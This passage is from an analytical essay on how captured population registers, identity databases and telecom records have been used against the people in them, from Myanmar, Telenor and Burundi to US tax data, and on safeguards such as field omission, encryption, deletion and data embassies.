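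The junta began enforcing conscription in February 2024, and even the old lists were good enough for this. In one village in the Ayeyarwady region, officials used residency lists to choose 35 men and women. A resident quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Forced recruitment underway in Myanmar's Ayeyarwady region* said the officials did not need to go door to door because the family lists already had the information.

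The junta needed better data to hunt its opponents. In 2022 it ordered mobile users to register their SIM cards again with their identity number, address and photograph. Rohingya without identity cards lost their phone service, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. The same year, the immigration ministry began copying old paper records, which it said covered 52 million citizens, into a national database. In Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025), an immigration officer said her colleagues often had to guess what was written on the forms. To correct the errors, the ministry began scanning the fingerprints, faces and irises of everyone over ten, and in 2024 it started issuing a ten-digit identity number that people now need for a passport.

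The new database flags people wanted for arrest. Officials have checked travellers against it at airports and passport offices since at least 2023, and in March 2025 police began doing so with tablets at highway checkpoints. Several campaign groups say the system uses artificial intelligence to recognise faces, but Frontier's sources said that in practice officers typed in identity card details by hand.

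Police in Mandalay Region used the system to arrest 1,657 people between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, including alleged deserters and people accused of ordinary crimes. Elsewhere, police stopped two women and a man wanted for "financing terrorism" in mid-March, and in late May they reportedly arrested a university student who had not known the database listed her for the same offence. Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes an official order confirming that the authorities use the system against activists as well as deserters and fugitives.

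These arrests are better evidence of a record's effect than most of what is known about Afghanistan. Before the tablets, soldiers at checkpoints usually just glanced at people's cards and faces, so they would probably have let the student through. But nobody knows how many of the junta's arrests depend on the database. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026), in *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, cite a count of more than 30,000 political arrests since the coup and concede that the system's full impact is hard to measure. A bus driver told Frontier that the tablets moved unpredictably between checkpoints, so if researchers could obtain arrest records, they could compare arrests at the same checkpoint on days with and without a tablet.

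The database has also created business for brokers with contacts in the government. A teacher who had joined the civil disobedience movement paid one about $16 to find out whether he was listed. He was not, so he could travel without fear.

### Telenor and its customers

The Norwegian state owns 54 percent of Telenor, which began operating in Myanmar in 2014 and had more than 18 million customers there by 2021. The company stored their names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and locations, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, supports the customers' lawsuit, so its account is one side of a legal dispute.

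After the coup, the military regularly asked for data on suspected opponents. The claimants in the case against Telenor know of at least 1,253 phone numbers whose data the company's subsidiary handed over. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* that Telenor has admitted it never refused a request.

One of the numbers belonged to Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. The military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021. Telenor's staff judged that sharing them would probably lead to his arrest, but the company complied. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the junta hanged him the following July. The timing suggests that the data may have helped soldiers find him, but he was a prominent opponent, and they may have had other leads.

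Aung Thu, an activist, was already in custody when the military requested his records in September 2021, so the data must have played a different role in his case. The authorities had withdrawn a sedition charge against him, but on 17 October they arrested him again at the prison gate and charged him under terrorism laws. He received a five-year sentence. SOMO thinks the phone data probably helped to convict him, although he never saw the evidence.

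Telenor says it had no real choice, because its employees in Myanmar risked prison, torture or the death penalty if they disobeyed. That is a serious defence, given how the junta treated its opponents. But it applies better to the staff in Yangon than to headquarters in Norway, which, according to the lawsuit, reviewed several requests and recommended compliance.

### The sale

In July 2021 Telenor announced it would sell its Myanmar subsidiary. It later cited the junta's demands that it install monitoring equipment as a reason for leaving, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar clients sue Norway's Telenor for giving data to junta*. SOMO filed a complaint against the sale on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations, but Telenor completed the sale in March 2022. The claimants say all the customer data and installed surveillance equipment went to a company with links to the military.

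As far as is known, Telenor had handed over the data of only about one in 14,000 customers before it sold the business and passed on the data of all of them. Most of those customers were of no interest to the military, but anyone who later came under suspicion would already be in the files. The activist Ko Ye had seen the danger and asked Telenor to delete his data, but the company refused, according to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*. Deleting everyone's data before the sale would presumably have exposed local staff to the same threats as refusing the junta's requests.

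UNHCR had a similar problem in Bangladesh. It could have stopped registering refugees, but it could not have recovered the data the government already had, and withdrawing would have left the refugees with less protection. Both organisations were independent of the governments that wanted the records, but neither could have put the records out of those governments' reach by leaving.

### Proceedings in Norway

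In December 2025 the Norwegian body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for companies found that Telenor had not adequately examined the human rights risks of operating in Myanmar and of leaving, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit*. The following April, a Swedish non-profit sued the company on behalf of the customers whose data it had shared, seeking about €9,000 for each.

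Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September 2026. *Myanmar-saken* (Andersrød, 2026) reports preliminary charges against the company in two investigations. One concerns possible complicity in crimes against humanity between the coup and the sale. The other concerns the transfer of surveillance equipment covered by sanctions. Telenor is suspected of selling this equipment without the foreign ministry's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). The police have not charged any individuals.

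Two days after the raid, a district court allowed the customers' lawsuit to proceed as a class action. It covers everyone affected unless they opt out (B.T., *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre*, 2026), including people in Myanmar who may be afraid to put their names to a claim or may not know that Telenor shared their data. Telenor has appealed, arguing that the case does not meet the legal conditions for a class action.

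Another customer has complained to the authority that monitors Norway's compliance with European rules, arguing that the Norwegian government failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

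## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight record systems covered so far. The time to use is the time from the change of control to the first well-documented use of the records against the people in them. The table also includes later stages where they matter.

| Record | Original purpose | Sensitive field, and was it already there? | Route of capture | Time to use | Did staff cooperate? | Evidence of use | Evidence of added harm |
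|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population registers | Local administration | Religion, yes; descent, added in 1941 | Occupation, 1940 | 8 months to registration, 26 to mass deportation | Yes, nearly all | Strong | Probable, size unknown |
| Munich Roma registry | Policing travellers | Police label, yes; racial grades, added later | Lawful succession, 1933 | 7 years to mass deportation | Yes | Good for the files' transfer, indirect for arrests | Plausible |
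| International Criminal Police Commission | Catching fugitives | Roma registry, yes; race, added to search forms | Annexation of the host country, 1938 | No use for deportation shown | Yes, at headquarters | Weak | None found |
| Rwandan identity papers and registers | Tax and identification | Ethnicity, yes | Decolonisation, 1962 | About 15 years to quotas, 32 to genocide | Yes, including many mayors | Strong | Strong for some individuals, total unknown |
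| Afghan payroll and biometric systems | Pay, vetting, identity cards | Employer, yes | Collapse, 2021 | Under 3 months | Many fled or refused | Good for personnel files, thin for biometrics | Plausible |
| Rohingya refugee lists | Aid and vetting for return | Refugee status and origin, yes | Transfer by Bangladesh | No arrest shown | Bangladesh sent the data | Strong for vetting only | Some refused recognition |
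| Myanmar household and identity records | Residence and identification | "Wanted" flag, added by the junta | Coup, 2021 | About 2 years | Yes | Strong | Good for some arrests |
| Telenor customer data | Phone service | Calls and location, yes | Orders to the company, then its sale | Months | Yes, under threat | Strong | Plausible in individual cases |

For most of the cases, the evidence that persecutors used the records is stronger than the evidence that the records added to the harm. The added harm depends on what the persecutors would have done without the records.

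### Patterns and the number of cases behind them

Most of these systems began with ordinary work. Dutch clerks tracked residents, Belgian officials collected taxes, and Telenor ran a phone network. The Munich registry and the American military database in Afghanistan are exceptions. Police built the Munich registry to harass travelling families, and the Nazis took that persecution further. Soldiers collected much of the data in Afghanistan to find insurgents.

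In three cases the hostile regime took existing records and added the field that identified its targets. The Germans added descent to the Dutch municipal cards, Ritter's institute added racial grades to police files on Roma, and Myanmar's junta added a flag for people it wanted to arrest. The older records supplied names, addresses and family ties, which take years to collect. How long it took to fill in the new field depended on who provided the information. Dutch Jews declared their Jewish grandparents themselves, and nearly every municipality had sent in its returns within four months. Ritter's staff had to reconstruct family trees and were still writing assessments in 1944, eight years after they began.

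Rwanda and Afghanistan do not fit this pattern, because the existing records already identified the people being targeted. Rwandan killers could identify Tutsi by the ethnicity printed on their identity cards, and the Taliban could find former soldiers on the payroll.

Current addresses and working staff mattered as much as the archive. The Dutch deportation office depended on mayors who reported when Jews moved, and Rwandan mayors signed the cards and kept the files that could show a card was false. According to Seltzer and Anderson, Stalin's officials had used census returns to find members of minorities for forced migration, but by 1937 they apparently got names from other systems and used the census mainly for totals. Seltzer and Anderson also find that, of their six Holocaust cases, only those in Germany and Poland can be attributed solely to Nazi initiatives, so in the other four, people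 other than the Nazis contributed to the misuse or to proposals that invited it.

Almost all the evidence about what happens when a regime takes over a register or database without its staff comes from Afghanistan. Even there, the Taliban's failure to identify a former commander could be due to missing data just as easily as to a lack of technicians.

Records seem to matter most when the people using them do not know the people they are looking for. Rwanda provides the best evidence, since a Hutu card could save a Tutsi at a distant roadblock but was much less use among neighbours. Two other cases fit this pattern but do not allow the same comparison. The student arrested in Myanmar would probably have passed a checkpoint that had no tablet. The officer who described the brass tags on the San Carlos reservation thought any American who tried to remember the residents' names would soon be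 lost, but could find anyone with numbers and a book.

The time between a regime taking over records and using them varies too much to suggest a rule. The Taliban used personnel files within weeks or months. Rwanda is the only case here in which the gap before a record was used in killing lasted a generation: the ethnic entry on identity cards was still there 32 years after colonial rule ended, when killers used it to identify victims in the genocide.

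### Burundi in 1972

Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, suffered mass killing 22 years before the Rwandan genocide, and no one has shown that the killers there used a captured ethnic register. Belgium had ruled the two countries together as Ruanda-Urundi, and both had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In Burundi the Tutsi held power. On 29 April 1972 Hutu insurgents attacked towns in the south. They killed perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people in the first week, most of them Tutsi, according to Lemarchand (2009) in *The Burundi Genocide*. The army and the ruling party's youth league then killed Hutu across the country for months. *Obedience and Selective Genocide in Burundi* (2015) puts the dead at between 100,000 and 300,000. The killers mainly targeted Hutu who were educated, wealthy or in positions of power, according to Ingelaere and Paviotti (2023) in *The waxing and waning of ethnic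 boundaries*.

Under Belgian rule, Burundians carried identity papers that recorded their ethnicity. Officials issued these booklets across the whole territory from 1930, and Piton describes a page with one space for "Rwandan" or "Burundian" and another for Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. The ethnic entry had gone by 1994, when Block reported from Burundi in *Burundi hovers on the edge of Armageddon* that the country had no card like Rwanda's. It is unclear when the entry disappeared, so the papers people carried in 1972 may or may not have shown it.

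An ethnic card would have done little to help the regime find the people it wanted to kill. Hutu made up about 80 percent of the population, and the government could not kill them all without destroying the country it ruled. It needed to know which Hutu were teachers, students, officials or soldiers. Those running schools, ministries and barracks already knew who worked or studied there, and colleagues and classmates could say who was Hutu.

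In Burundi in 1972, Tutsi pupils drew up lists of their Hutu classmates, and soldiers and youth-league members came into classrooms and called students out by name. According to a missionary document quoted in Lemarchand's *Le génocide de 1972 au Burundi* (2002), men came to a technical school in Bujumbura, then the capital, to arrest 46 pupils and found only 26 of them there. The men must have had a list, since they came for pupils who were absent. In Global Voices' *Burundi’s troubled history of the untold 1972 Hutu genocide* (2023), an interviewee, Quinlan, suggests that the government had obtained information about Hutu students and teachers from the youth league.

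In the countryside, neighbours supplied names too. Russell (2012), in *Talking Politics and Watching the Border in Northern Burundi, c. 1960–1972*, interviewed survivors who remembered roadblocks, lists and denunciations. People informed on one another out of fear, to settle grudges or to gain property, and owning a bicycle could be enough to get someone killed. One woman recalled that the killers had made no distinction between ethnic groups and that "it was all on money". Few other survivors agreed with her, but her account suggests that when selection depended on informers, victims could be chosen for reasons that had little to do with ethnicity.

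Besides identifying people, the lists made arrests look like lawful policing, which helps to explain why many people answered a summons that led to their death. A list could have this effect even if its carrier could not read it, as Russell thinks was true of many youth-league members.

Burundi therefore shows that a regime can kill selectively on a huge scale without an ethnic register. Records may still have mattered, because the killers seem to have combined institutional knowledge of who was a student or a soldier with personal knowledge of who was Hutu. It was not a case of capture, because President Michel Micombero had been in power since 1966. It fits the pattern about strangers fairly well, since the regime had few known records of ethnicity and relied on people who knew the victims.

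Even so, descent became an issue, and informers might not have known enough about it. In late May an American diplomat reported that the army now counted a soldier as Hutu if he had one Hutu grandparent. By that standard, about a hundred Hutu were thought to still be alive in the army, and some 150 had been executed the night before. We do not know whether officers established the soldiers' ancestry from files or from gossip.

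### Registers that changed hands without mass abuse

Some registers have passed to new regimes that did not use them for mass persecution. South Africa is a useful example because the apartheid government had already used its register to do great harm. The Population Registration Act of 1950 classified everyone by race, and Seltzer and Anderson cite a description of it as the "cornerstone" of apartheid. After the 1994 election, a government led by people the system had oppressed took over the state's records and did not use them to persecute the white minority.

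The Dutch government got its registers back in 1945 with the J still on the cards, and in Rwanda the RPF took over communal files that recorded who was Hutu. These examples show that what happens to a register depends heavily on what the new rulers want, and that the register has little influence on what they want.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the cases in the table were chosen because they ended badly or because people feared they would. They therefore show that the capture of a register or database can contribute to killing, but not how often it does.

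Cases of persecution alone, however many, cannot show how often captured registers are used for persecution. If, to use invented figures, 200 registers passed to new regimes over a century and ten of those regimes used them for mass persecution, the rate would be 5 percent. A historian who studied only those ten cases would find a captured register in every one, whether the total was 20 registers or 2,000. To estimate the rate, the historian would also need to count the registers that nobody wrote about because nothing happened.

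The United Nations list of 65 countries with population registers at the end of 1967 would be a good place to start, because the UN compiled it without knowing what would happen to the registers. Researchers could follow each register through every later coup, revolution, occupation and collapse, and record whether the new rulers kept it and whom they used it against. At least one register would count as used against people, since Rwanda is on the list. Afghanistan and Burma are on it too, although the Taliban captured much newer systems than the one the UN counted. Afghanistan would supply several observations, because it also changed regimes in 1973, 1978, 1992, 1996 and 2001.

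Such a study would still miss some abuse. Police can use a register for years without leaving evidence, and governments destroy incriminating files, as the Dutch government did with the marked cards in 1946. The known cases may therefore leave out some harmful captures as well as most of the harmless ones. Probably many more harmless captures are missing than harmful ones, but nobody can say how many more without a count.

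### Tax and health records in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Control of records can also pass through an ordinary election. Donald Trump, who had promised mass deportations, returned to office in the United States in January 2025. That April the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, could ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of people under criminal investigation, for example for staying in the country after a final order to leave. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns because the IRS encouraged them to and the law made the returns confidential.

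ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS supplied about 47,000, or fewer than 4 percent.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In May 2025 Dabney Friedrich, a federal judge in Washington, refused to block the agreement, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. In a separate case in November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the August transfer had broken tax confidentiality law and suspended the policy.

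Federal health officials also shared data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that ICE would get access to the personal data of Medicaid's 79 million members, including home addresses and ethnicity. Twenty states sued. In August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred ICE from using those states' data for immigration enforcement. In December he ruled that ICE could use basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not health records.

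The tax case closely resembles the Dutch one in one respect. ICE already had the names of the people it wanted and needed their addresses, so tax files were useful to it even though they didn't record immigration status. People in both countries had also given their details for an ordinary purpose. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, announced her departure the same week the agreement was signed, but the agency went on to share addresses without her.

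The differences are much greater. The aim was deportation under existing law, not murder, and the constitution and confidentiality statutes remained in force. Immigrant groups and state governments could sue, and some won. The case is therefore closer to a government's misuse of its own records, as when the Census Bureau helped with the internment of Japanese Americans, than to the capture of records by an occupying or successor regime.

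The number of addresses transferred does not measure how many arrests they led to. Researchers could compare arrests among the 47,000 people whose addresses the IRS supplied with arrests among the others on ICE's list. They would have to account for the possibility that people with a matching tax record had steadier jobs and homes, which could have made them easier to find anyway.

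## Safeguards and whether they survive a change of regime

Courts and confidentiality laws limited what ICE could do with American tax and health records, but a junta or an occupying army can ignore both. A safeguard against capture has to work even when the adversary controls the building and staff and can change the law. Seltzer and Anderson think few safeguards are absolute, but that each can discourage misuse by making it more expensive or politically harder.

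The table lists the main safeguards roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Safeguard | Against seizure of the building | Against pressure on staff | Against new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive field never recorded | Holds | Holds | Weak: the regime can order a new registration |
| Samples and deliberate error | Hold if no exact copy exists | Hold if no exact copy exists | Weak, for the same reason |
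| Decentralised registers | Slow the regime down | Fail if local staff obey | Fail |
| Linking file kept abroad | Mostly holds | Depends on the foreign holder | Depends on the foreign holder |
| Biometrics only on a person's card | Holds | Holds | Weak: the regime can order people to show their cards |
| Encryption with keys abroad | Holds until someone breaks the cipher | Fails while staff can still log in | Depends on the foreign holder |
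| Planned deletion | Holds if it reaches every copy in time | Depends on who gives the order | Useless if it comes too late |
| Legal confidentiality | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Leaving out the sensitive field

Officials cannot be forced to hand over information that was never recorded, so Seltzer and Anderson call not recording it the ultimate safeguard. They name two countries that adopted this safeguard after wartime abuses. They report that the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register shortly after the Second World War. This cannot be entirely right, because the published results of the Dutch censuses of 1947, 1960 and 1971 include church membership.

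A French law of January 1978 prohibited computer records that directly or indirectly revealed people's racial origins, trade union membership, or political, philosophical or religious opinions without those people's express agreement. The word "indirectly" matters because a surname or place of birth can reveal someone's origins even if the form has no box for them.

Omitting religion from the census offers only limited protection. The French census had not asked about religion since 1872, yet the German and Vichy authorities still registered Jews in 1940 and 1941. The Vichy law of June 1941 gave Jews a month to declare their family circumstances, occupation and property to the local prefect. Without an existing record, a regime needs more time and has to rely on people to identify themselves. Almost all Jews in the Netherlands did so, but more people might keep quiet if they knew the government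 could not check.

When officials leave a field out of a register to protect people, they have to guess who will need protection. Some dangerous facts also can't be left out. An army payroll like Afghanistan's, for example, has to record who served.

Not recording ethnicity also makes discrimination harder to measure. Seltzer and Anderson note that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups were among the strongest supporters of detailed questions about ethnicity. They wanted official recognition and needed the figures to support programmes that made up for past discrimination.

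### Samples and deliberate error

A sample survey can measure discrimination without listing everyone in a minority. A 5 percent sample, for example, leaves 95 percent of the population out of the file. But if statisticians draw the sample evenly from a whole register and publish results for small areas, it can still produce mesodata, which are figures detailed enough to show where a minority is concentrated.

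In the earlier example, one block has 212 members of a minority and the four neighbouring blocks have none. A random 5 percent sample would include about 11 members, all on the first block. The chance of missing all 212 is 0.95²¹², about one in 53,000. A survey that first picks a few towns, and then a few clusters of homes in each, would probably not include the block.

Statisticians can also put errors into the data deliberately, for example by swapping answers between records. In the earlier imaginary country of five million people, 40,000 belong to the minority. Suppose the office changes a random 1 percent of the entries for minority membership. It hides 400 members and wrongly marks 49,600 other people, so the register now shows 89,200 members, of whom only 39,600, or 44 percent, really belong. A researcher who knows the error rate can still recover the true total:

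(89,200 − 0.01 × 5,000,000) / (1 − 0.02) = 40,000

The police cannot tell which entries are wrong unless they have other evidence. But a brutal enough regime might arrest all 89,200 people, so the errors would put others in danger. The errors also protect nobody if the office keeps a correct copy. Neither samples nor deliberate errors suit a payroll or pension register, which needs a correct entry for every person.

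### Dividing the records

After the war, the Netherlands deliberately kept its population register decentralised, according to Seltzer and Anderson. Decentralisation would probably do little against an occupier who controlled the whole country, because town halls also held the cards in 1940, and nearly all of them did what Lentz asked.

Decentralisation works better when some of the record-keepers are out of the adversary's reach. It protected members of the International Criminal Police Commission, whose main files stayed in their own countries when Germany took over the headquarters. If an invader holds only part of a country, however, a central database can be safer than local records, because the government can cut off access from offices in the occupied towns but cannot cut off access to paper cards stored there.

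Another approach is to separate people's names from their answers. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey whose organisers kept anonymous answers in one file, identities in a second, and a "bridge" linking the two in a third. They kept the bridge file in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order them to produce it.

An occupier who seized the first two files would know who had taken part but not what each person had said. He might still identify some people from their answers, since a village may have only one 43-year-old female dentist. He could also threaten the researchers until they asked their foreign colleagues for the bridge file, so those colleagues would need instructions to refuse. This arrangement is practical for a survey, where researchers rarely need to link the files, but a welfare office has to link names to entitlements every day.

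### Biometrics on a person's own card

Biometrics are difficult to protect in a central database because, as ICRC (2021) explains, they cannot be stored the way websites store passwords. A website keeps only a *hash*, a scrambled value that changes completely if a single character of the password changes. Two scans of the same finger always differ slightly, so the software has to accept a close match, such as 95 percent, and hashing would destroy the similarity between the scans.

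The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't keep a biometric database of the people it helps, because hackers could break into it or authorities could take it by legal or coercive means. Its biometrics policy, ICRC (2019), allows it to store a fingerprint on a card that the recipient keeps. At a distribution point, a scanner compares the recipient's finger with the print on the card.

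The policy also requires staff to assess in advance whether the organisation could resist a government's demand for the data. They can give biometrics to an authority only if five conditions are met, including that the transfer serves someone's vital interest and that the person concerned, if traceable, has been told and does not object. Anyone who declines to give biometrics must still receive help, but Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh did not think they could refuse and still get help.

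The main drawback is that the organisation cannot tell whether someone has registered twice under different names, as Swissinfo's *Biometrics in humanitarian action* points out. Finding duplicates normally requires comparing each new person with everyone already enrolled. Biometric Update's *Decentralized biometric system proposed for privacy in ICRC aid distribution* mentions research on doing this without storing all the biometrics in one place. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who describe the ICRC's decision as insiders, write that the ICRC ruled out central databases only in the short term.

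Keeping fingerprints on cards protects people if the ICRC's offices are searched, but not at a roadblock, where a soldier has both the card and its holder in front of him. In Rwanda, the ethnic entry on identity cards put Tutsi in danger. Even a card with no ethnic entry can show that its holder received aid from a particular organisation, and a fingerprint match proves that the card is theirs. The aid agency may also still have a list of names and addresses.

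### Encryption and its keys

Encryption makes a record unreadable to anyone without a secret number, called the *key*. With a common key length of 256 bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try one by one. A regime that seized an encrypted disk but not the key could not read the records on it. The data on the American biometric readers sold online was not encrypted.

The government or a donor can keep the encryption keys in another country. The database then has to request a key from abroad to decrypt the records, and the foreign holder can stop supplying keys if the capital falls.

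A working register whose decryption keys are held abroad still has to decrypt records for its staff. A regime that arrives before the foreign key-holder cuts off access can order a clerk to log in and copy everything. At a thousand records a second, copying a register of ten million people would take less than three hours. If the key-holder allowed only 50,000 records a day, it would take 200 days, but a busy welfare system might need more records than that each day for ordinary work.

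Coercion can continue after access is cut off. Officials under threat may ask the key-holder to restore it, and they will have a good argument, because pensioners and nurses are no longer being paid. The key-holder also has to decide which claimant is the legitimate government, and this may be much harder during a coup than during an invasion.

Someone who holds a copy of encrypted data can also keep it until better methods of attack exist. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.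 They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, urged organisations to switch to post-quantum methods much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

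It is unclear what this means for a seized register. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, which computers use to exchange keys and check signatures, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods. Files on a disk usually have a different type of encryption, so a stolen disk would probably be most vulnerable if its key had been encrypted or sent using one of the weak methods.

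An organisation can re-encrypt its own files with a better method, but not a copy that someone else has taken. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Even if they succeed only decades from now, a fingerprint could still identify its owner.

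### Deletion and confidentiality laws

Routine deletion limits how much data a new regime can capture. Suppose an army has 200,000 members, and 20,000 leave and are replaced each year. After twenty years, its payroll database will cover 600,000 people if it keeps every record, but only about 220,000 if it deletes records a year after people leave. The army will still need some records of former members to pay their pensions, but these don't need to include details such as the names of their uncles.

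Emergency deletion is hard because someone has to order it before the government falls. Officials may hesitate to destroy records they will need if the government survives, and the order may look like an admission of defeat. In August 2021, 35 civil society groups called for Afghanistan's biometric and identity systems to be shut down and securely erased wherever possible, according to Biometric Update's *Urgent call to erase biometric, digital ID databases in Afghanistan*. By then the Taliban had seized some of the equipment. The Dutch resistance's attack on the Amsterdam register also came late.

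Deletion can also harm the people in the records. Afghans who had served with British special forces needed payment records to prove it, and refugees may need old registers to prove their citizenship or reclaim a house. Keeping a copy abroad can solve this problem if the copy is safe there.

Confidentiality laws are the weakest protection because a new regime can repeal them. Officials may also ignore these laws without a change of regime. Seltzer and Anderson found that the director of the US Census Bureau was willing to ignore the confidentiality law to help check on individual Japanese Americans before Congress received the 1942 bill that suspended it.

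These laws are still worth having, since most threats to people's data come from their own government, which courts can sometimes restrain. The laws also determine what officials collect and how long they keep it, which limits what a later regime can find.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine had to apply several of these safeguards at once. Its law had required the government to run its systems on servers in its own buildings. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to allow government data to move to commercial cloud services, as Microsoft described in a report that June. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Ministries moved copies of their data abroad, some on suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon supplied.

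The justice ministry also closed its registers, including those for property and companies, when the invasion began. While they were closed, people could not sell a home or register a company. The ministry reopened them in stages, at first only to approved notaries and officials, and blocked access from occupied areas. A Russian officer who took over a notary's office could therefore seize the computer and paper files but could not necessarily search the national register.

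Moving a database abroad does not protect data that an adversary has already copied. Russia had been collecting data before its troops invaded Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in April 2022 that hackers had raided a national database of car insurance policies in January and breached the interior ministry on the eve of the invasion. Analysts told the agency that such data could help Russia find people likely to resist an occupation.

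Shortly before the invasion, the United States warned the United Nations that Russia was drawing up lists of Ukrainians to kill or send to camps. Residents of occupied towns later told journalists and human rights investigators that soldiers had come with lists of veterans, activists and local officials. It is rarely clear who compiled these lists or how. The names could have come from stolen databases, files in local offices, social media or collaborators. Researchers could compare towns that removed their military enlistment files before the Russians arrived with similar towns that did not. If the files mattered, soldiers should have found more veterans in the towns that left them behind.

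The occupation authorities also created their own records. At *filtration* points, where they screened people leaving combat zones, they took fingerprints and photographs and searched phones. They pressured residents to take Russian passports by making it hard to get health care or a pension without one. Ukraine's ability to keep its registers out of Russian hands did not prevent Russia from registering the people who remained.

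Copies abroad are also vulnerable to attack, and although each extra copy makes a register harder to destroy, it gives attackers another place to steal the data from. In December 2024 hackers disabled dozens of registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, an attack Ukrainian officials described as a Russian operation. A pro-Russian group claimed that it had copied the data and deleted the backups, including some in Poland. Officials restored the registers over the following weeks, so at least some copies must have survived, but the group may still have any data it copied.

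### Estonia's data embassy

In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set up a *data embassy*, a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter or search it without Estonia's permission. The servers hold copies of important records, including the population, land and business registers, so that Estonia's government could keep working if it lost control of its territory.

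If an invader bombed the data centres in Tallinn or altered the land register to take people's homes, Estonia would still have a reliable copy in Luxembourg. But that copy would not make it any harder for an occupier who seized the Tallinn servers intact to read the population register.

The data embassy could still help indirectly, because officials might be more willing to erase the servers in Tallinn if they knew they would not be destroying the state's only record of who owned what. To keep the data from an occupier, Estonia would also need a tested way to erase or lock those servers, and someone with the authority to use it before the occupier took the building.

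### René Carmille and resistance by officials

Technical safeguards may give officials more time, but some officials will still have to decide whether to obey. Seltzer and Anderson hope professional codes of ethics can provide a rallying point when the law fails. They also name officials who acted against such ethics, including René Carmille, who ran the French national statistical service under Vichy, but many others remember him as a saboteur who died for his resistance.

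In August 1940 Carmille, an army comptroller and expert on punched cards, proposed a register of the French population based on a personal identity number. Lévy (2020) writes in *Justice pour René Carmille* that its hidden purpose was to prepare to mobilise an army against the Germans. Carmille's staff put the records of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on punched cards. To update the soldiers' addresses, the staff held a census of occupations in the unoccupied zone in July 1941, which included "Are you of the Jewish race?" as question 11.

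Lévy, who admires Carmille, argues that Question 11 was a decoy. Carmille needed court clerks to copy birth records for his identity numbers, and he accepted the question to keep the Vichy authorities cooperative. He also promised to process the separate register of Jews that Vichy had ordered that June, then told his staff to delay the work. After almost three years, they had produced only an unfinished table of anonymous statistics from about 110,000 forms. Carmille may instead have opposed Question 11 but been unable to keep it out.

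No one has found evidence that the police used the answers to Question 11 to arrest anyone. According to Lévy, their only use was to excuse a few young men from compulsory youth camps because they had declared themselves Jewish. That was harmless in itself, but it suggests that staff could find individual answers. French police arrested more than 13,000 people in the Paris roundup of July 1942, mainly using their own file of foreign Jews.

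The evidence of sabotage is harder to assess. Carmille gave his instructions to delay orally, so the main trace they left is the delay itself. Slow work also had innocent causes, since many of the people on the forms had been born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and had no identity number. Carmille's service made mistakes in its ordinary work too, and its Clermont-Ferrand office gave the wife of Marshal Pétain, Vichy's head of state, two different numbers.

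Whatever the reason for the delay, Carmille resisted in other ways. According to Lévy, he had the mobilisation files destroyed after the Germans occupied southern France in November 1942. He passed the design of a new identity card to British intelligence, and his service used death notices to provide false cards for resisters and Jews. The Gestapo arrested and tortured him in February 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

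But Seltzer and Anderson fault him for the risky data collection he proposed, not for his loyalties. They fault Henri Bunle, the head of an older statistical office, on the same grounds. The case against Bunle is more direct because he offered in the spring of 1941 to compile the information that prefects had gathered on Jews, though Vichy turned him down.

Carmille's system was dangerous whatever he intended. Police and statisticians jointly drafted a law that made people report every change of address, and in 1942 alone his service recorded about 4.4 million moves. The addresses could help him call up soldiers, but also help the police find fugitives. In Algeria, the first digit of the identity number he devised distinguished Jews from other residents. Lévy also mentions these codes, and acknowledges that the Allies used Carmille's cards in a discriminatory way to mobilise troops in North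 Africa.

Both accounts of Carmille can therefore be true. He may have protected Jews from one register while building another that a more obedient director could have used against them. In 1941 an outsider would have struggled to tell him from Lentz, since both were capable technicians who offered an authoritarian government a better way to track its population. People in the register could not know which kind of official ran it, and the Gestapo could replace that official at any time.

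## What the cases imply for global monitoring systems

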